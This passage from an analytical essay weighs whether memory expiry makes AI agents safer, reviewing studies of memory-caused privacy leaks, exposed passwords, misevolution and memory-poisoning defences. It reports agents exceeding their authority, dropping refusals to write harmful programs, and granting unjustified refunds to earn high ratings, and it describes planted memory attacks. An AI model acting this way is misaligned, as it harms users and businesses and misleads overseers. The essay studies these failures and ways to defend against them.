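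The messages came from simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each, and from real Enron mailboxes. On the simulated messages, memory-caused violations rose to 30% to 50% of probes in designs that keep entries for a long time and search them broadly. They stayed at about 10% to 20% in a short-term memory that holds only the most recent items. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, but the designs ranked in the same order. An agent without memory scores zero by definition, so even the short-term memory did some harm.

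These rates don't show how often a deployed agent would fail, because the researchers chose probes on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run. With randomly chosen messages, the rates were lower but still trended upward. The language model that judged the replies was also too strict. A person checked 855 pairs of replies, including 161 in which the judge had attributed a violation to memory. The person agreed with the judge on 81 of those 161 and found no cases that it had missed. The true rates may therefore be about half the reported ones, and lower still for the registrar, where the person confirmed fewer than a third of the judge's findings.

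Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain the upward trend because they don't depend on the size of the store. That is doubtful for one kind of error. In 26 of the 159 disagreements, the judge treated a person's own data as a leak of someone else's. This mistake can happen only if the store already contains that person's data, which becomes more likely as the store grows. Since these were a minority of the errors, correcting them would probably still leave an upward trend, though possibly a less steep one.

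The researchers also shuffled the interactions before building the store. Violations still rose with the store's size in several designs, so they concluded that its contents matter more than their order of arrival.

### Why the short-term memory did better

The short-term memory's result looks like evidence for expiry, but the design differs from the others in more than how long it keeps entries. Al-Tawaha and colleagues rated each design from 0 to 1 on several properties, based on its code and retrieval records:

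| Design | Loss of old content | Preference for recent entries | Search by meaning | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | little |
| Long-term memory | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | large |
| Generative Agents | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | large |
| Self-Controlled Memory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | large |
| MemTree | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | large |
| MemoryBank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | plotted, no figure given |

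MemTree loses almost as much old content as the short-term memory, because it merges entries into summaries, yet its violations rose much more. Losing old content is evidently not enough to limit the rise. The short-term memory is also the only design in this table that doesn't search by meaning. When a diabetic patient writes to the assistant, the short-term memory returns the last few messages on any subject, and these may not mention diabetes. That makes a leak less likely, but it probably also makes the answer less useful, which the study didn't measure. An agent with a 30-day TTL would still search its remaining entries by meaning.

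The study comes closest to testing a decay schedule with Generative Agents, which ranks entries partly by recency. This design had one of the larger increases, especially at the medical practice, where 13 overlapping patient histories gave it many similar entries to confuse. The result counts against relying on soft forgetting for safety, although the study didn't vary the decay rate.

Even an exact violation rate for MemoryBank would be weak evidence of whether its forgetting curve makes an agent safer. MemoryBank would seem to offer a better test because its original design has such a curve. But Al-Tawaha and colleagues rated their version high for loss of old content because it replaces original entries with summaries, not because of the curve.

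Summaries themselves caused violations. In one example, the software combined an email offering one employee £15,000 in severance pay with another offering a colleague £25,000, producing a summary that gave a range for European staff. The agent then promised £20,000 to a third employee. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations. A forgetting rule that merges old records before deleting them, as AWS's optional nightly workflow does, could therefore create some of the problems that forgetting is meant to prevent.

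### From the size of the store to a TTL

A TTL stops a store from growing indefinitely. If an agent adds r interactions a day and each lasts T days, the store levels off at

number of stored interactions = r × T

If violations depend mainly on how much the store holds, they should level off as well. The Enron mailbox averaged about three emails a day, so a 30-day TTL would leave roughly 90 in the store, less than half of the smallest store Al-Tawaha and colleagues built. The agent would presumably stay near the low end of the curve. At 200 jobs a day, the store would level off at 6,000, more than the largest store in the study, and a 30-day limit might take effect too late to make any difference.

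This calculation assumes that the latest 90 emails are no more dangerous than the first 90. The latest ones may be more dangerous, because a new message is more likely to involve the same people and projects as recent emails than as old ones. The study always built its stores from the beginning of the stream, so it never tested a store from which the oldest entries had expired.

Expiry would also prevent some violations more reliably than others. In the registrar test, the agent told a student that she still needed 29 credits after spring 2024, a figure it had copied from an audit for spring 2023. A six-month TTL would have removed that entry. It wouldn't stop the medical assistant from confusing two diabetic patients who wrote in the same week, or the registrar's agent from treating last month's approval of a course waiver as its own authority to approve one today. When a person checked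 the replies of agents with memory, contradictions were less common (40) than breaches of confidentiality (62) or authority (64).

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested another approach, a monitor that checks the retrieved entries before the model answers and looks for names and details that don't fit the current message. It caught 97.0% of memory-caused violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. Judging from the combined scores, only about half of its warnings were right at the medical practice and about two fifths at the registrar. The software could respond to a warning by dropping the suspect entries or by answering without memory, but the researchers didn't measure how much useful information it would lose by doing so.

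### Harmless notes and exposed passwords

A different danger for agents that run programs on a computer is following unsafe notes they wrote themselves. For example, a developer asks for a script that checks whether a service is working, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. In a later session, the agent follows the note and displays a password. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested 20 such tasks on two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, after putting fake passwords in the files.

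The researchers kept the unsafe note the same and surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless, routine conversations with developers. They recorded a violation if a fake password appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in its log of tool calls, so they needed no judge to detect violations.

Violations rose with the amount of harmless material in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 tasks) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20).

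The researchers suggest two reasons: safety instructions may carry less weight in a longer context, and routine talk about configurations may make passwords seem like ordinary material. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them because all the added conversations concerned software. Repeating it with the same amount of text about gardening would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

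Either way, age isn't the cause, because the added material could have been a day or a year old. Twenty thousand tokens is roughly 15,000 words, which a busy agent could write within a week. A cap on how much stored text enters the context would therefore address the problem sooner than a 30-day TTL. But neither rule would fix the note, which remains unsafe for as long as the agent keeps it.

### Ordinary lessons that weaken refusals

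In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that try to improve by learning from their own work. They call it misevolution when this process leads to harmful behaviour without an attacker. An agent can misevolve through changes to its model, memory, tools or workflow, and two of their experiments changed only its memory.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs. After each round, it drew strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context.

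| Condition | Refused | Produced the harmful program |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies from three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Warning the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost, so the strategies still influenced the agent after the warning.

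The first row shows that this agent would become safe again if it lost all its strategies. That supports emptying the store before a sensitive task, but gives little support for a TTL. The agent learned everything within three rounds of work, so its harmful strategies may be no older than its helpful ones. A TTL short enough to remove them before the next task would leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

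It is also unclear which strategies made the agent less likely to refuse. Perhaps one of them told the agent to complete every request, or perhaps any set of instructions about solving coding problems has this effect. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. Removing the strategies one at a time would help decide between these explanations. If a single strategy were responsible, a person could delete it and keep the rest.

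### A collapse after one refund

The other experiment used records of past actions and the feedback they received. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which an action that had earned good feedback was wrong for the new request. In one medical case, the agent had often succeeded by reassuring people. When a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

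Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record in more than 60% of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. Without the records, no model ever chose it. The same kind of warning reduced how often the models chose it, on average, from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers wrote these records by hand to make the wrong choice tempting, so the percentages measure how easily a misleading record can sway a model, not how often such records arise in practice.

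Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, that dealt with customers for 100 rounds. They gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

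Whether a TTL could have helped depends partly on how many customers the agent served each day. If it served ten a day, round 60 would come on day 6, and a 30-day TTL wouldn't yet have deleted anything. If it served one a day, the misleading refund would stay in the store until between day 80 and day 90. By then the agent would probably have granted other refunds and stored their high ratings.

A very short TTL might make this worse. An agent that remembers 100 customers has many examples of good service without a refund, but an agent that remembers only the last five may have one highly rated refund and four average ratings. Forgetting rules based on use or results wouldn't remove the refund record either, because the agent uses it often and it appears to work, as with the trick of leaving out the test log. Here too the remedy is to change the incentive, for instance by having a manager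 judge whether each refund was justified.

Ten test requests are a small sample, and the collapse occurred in a single reported simulation. The simulation shows that a dangerous change can happen before any expiry date, but not how often agents change that abruptly.

### Fading entries that nobody selects

Memory poisoning offers a clearer test of removal, because the experimenters know which entries are harmful. Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026), in *Weighted Memory Tree*, describe a system that arranges an agent's history as a tree of tasks, subtasks and actions. Each action starts with a score of 0.75 if it succeeded and 0.30 if it failed. When the software considers an entry for the model's context but doesn't select it, the score falls:

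new score = old score × ρ^m

Here ρ is the decay rate and m is the number of consecutive times the software has passed over the entry, up to a maximum. If ρ were 0.9, a successful action would fall from 0.75 to 0.40 after three misses. The passage of time alone has no effect. The system also summarizes finished subtasks and hides branches of the tree with low overall scores, but it keeps the original text.

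Dao and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated tasks whose histories contained 709 ordinary entries and 409 misleading ones that they had planted.

| Version | Planted entries still active | Critical steps compromised | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history in order | 100% | 99.5% | 18.3% |
| Tree without scores or decay | 0.9% | 63.1% | 43.1% |
| Tree without folding or hiding | 100% | 60.1% | 45.1% |
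| Complete system | 0.9% | 41.9% | 57.5% |

The system removed almost all of the planted entries from active use, but it did this equally well without scores or decay, because folding and hiding were responsible for the removal. Scores and decay still seem to have helped the software choose among the entries, since fewer steps went wrong in the complete system than in the version without them. The test doesn't separate the effect of decay from that of the starting scores.

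Folding happens whenever the agent finishes a subtask, so it presumably took many ordinary entries out of active use as well, but Dao and colleagues didn't count them. The rise in completed tasks suggests that the agent kept enough of what it needed, but each test covered a single task with its own history, not months of work. The recorded processing time of 0.08 milliseconds is too short to include a call to a language model, so parts of the test may have been simulated without one.

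Another weakness of the scores is that a false entry can start with a high one. Dao and colleagues give the example of an unofficial copy of a web page that lists a false author for a paper. Opening the page counts as a successful action, so the false entry starts at 0.75, the same as the entry from the official site. The false entry fades only if the software repeatedly selects the official one instead. The deployment agent's risky strategy would start with the same high score, and the software would have no better entry to select.

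### Fading entries that look suspicious

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, present DREAM, a system that fades entries according to suspicion. Each entry has a weight between 0 and 1, which the software multiplies by the entry's similarity to the current question. Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding and measures how well the entry holds its position relative to the rest of the store. Planted entries tend to be less stable, because attackers often construct them to match particular questions. An entry that does unusually badly gains suspicion. Its decay rate is then

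λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

- λ₀ is the basic decay rate.
- s is the entry's suspicion score, from 0 to 1.
- k determines how much suspicion speeds up the decay.
- c is a record of how useful the entry has been, from 0 to 1.

In each cycle, the software multiplies the weight by e^(−λ). An entry that is both stable and useful enough regains weight instead. The best settings for an agent that answers questions about hospital records were a λ₀ of 0.4 and a k of 10, which give these results for entries that start at full weight:

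| Entry | s | c | Weight after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious, never useful | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Very suspicious, apparently useful | 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Not suspicious, never useful | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

DREAM therefore removes almost all of a planted entry's weight in one cycle, unless the entry has a record of usefulness. As the last row shows, the lesson about backups would lose a third of its weight in every cycle if the agent hasn't needed it yet, although nothing about it is suspicious. Its weight would be 0.14 after five cycles and, with weekly cycles, practically zero by the next yearly migration. The risky strategy would probably keep more of its weight, because the agent wrote it in ordinary language and finds it useful every day.

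DREAM worked well against planted entries. On one set of hospital records, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 100% to 2.1% and raised the share of correct answers to ordinary questions from 70.8% to 85.0%. It also cut the success rate of a different attack, which enters the store through harmless-looking requests, from 90.7% to 1.6%. But when a general question-answering agent faced this second attack, 12.0% of attempts still succeeded with DREAM, while a language model that audited the memories stopped all of them.

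The benefit seems to depend on making suspicious entries fade faster than others. When k was set to zero, so that they faded no faster, the hospital agent answered 65.8% of ordinary questions correctly, 19 points below the full system and 5 below the agent with no defence, whose store was left alone. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing targeted fading with general fading.

One set of results raises doubts about how stable the method is. DREAM combines three measures of an entry's stability. When Liu and colleagues removed one measure, 77.0% of attacks on the hospital agent succeeded. When they used just one of the two remaining measures, the success rate was 2.1% for one and 3.7% for the other. It is not obvious why using the two together would let so many more attacks succeed.

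The main results don't include the number of ordinary entries that DREAM faded by mistake. The higher accuracy could mean that it kept nearly all of them, or that suppressing the planted entries helped more than losing some ordinary ones hurt.

### Asking the agent to repair its own memory

Chen and colleagues did check whether useful entries survived in MemSecBench, the benchmark that includes the outdated payment instruction. In its last stage, the agent receives a general request to repair its memory that doesn't name the harmful content. The agent succeeds only if it removes or neutralizes that content and preserves every useful memory named in a list that only the evaluators can see. The researchers ran 310 cases with each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model.

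Among the cases in which the harmful content had reached the store, the agents:

- removed or neutralized it in 86.3%;
- kept all the listed useful memories in 62.5%;
- did both in 56.1%.

In about 30% of cases, then, an agent dealt with the harmful content but damaged something useful. Losing even one useful memory counts as a failure, so the agents may have kept most of the useful ones in those cases. The judge, a language model, agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

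How often the agent repaired its memory depended heavily on the software around the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a memory system called A-MEM, it made a full repair in 87.6% of cases on the OpenClaw platform but in only 21.2% on Hermes.

The agents chose which memories to remove based on their content. Any TTL that counted from the date of writing would have deleted the useful memories before the harmful one, because the researchers loaded the useful memories first. The same is true whenever an attacker reaches an agent that has been working for some time. Expiry would limit how long an attack lasts, but by the time the harmful entry expired, every useful entry from before the attack would be gone too, unless it had been renewed.

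| System | Harmful entries | Useful entries | What drives removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Memory Tree | 99.1% out of active use | not counted | finished subtasks, results and missed selections |
| DREAM, hospital agent | successful attacks down from 100% to 2.1% | not counted in the main results | suspicion and past usefulness |
| MemSecBench repair | removed or neutralized in 86.3% of cases | all kept in 62.5% of cases | the agent's own judgement |

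None of the three uses an entry's age to decide what to remove, so their success isn't evidence for a timer.

### One agent, several lifetimes

None of these papers tests the same agent with several memory lifetimes and scores it on both safety and the lessons it keeps. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method could be adapted for this. Their simulated registrar works through six semesters of dated messages, which is long enough to compare TTLs of 7, 30 and 90 days with a store whose entries never expire. All the versions should use the same model and search by meaning, so that they differ only in how long entries last.

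Each TTL would need a control that deletes the same number of entries at random. If both led to the same number of violations, the benefit would come from the smaller store, and a cap on its size would work just as well. If the TTL led to fewer violations, the age of the deleted entries would matter as well as their number. Another version could restart an entry's TTL each time the agent retrieves it, to test whether renewal preserves the entries that cause violations.

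To measure how well agents retain lessons, the researchers could repeat a damaging situation after a year, as in the deployment agent's second migration. They could also plant a tempting shortcut, such as the link between refunds and ratings, and record how soon each agent adopted it and whether the agent relearned it after the memory expired.

Such a study would need more than the 40 probes that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used. With 40 probes, a TTL that cut violations from 30% to 15% would reduce them from 12 to 6, which could easily be chance. If each version were tested on separate probes, about 120 per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
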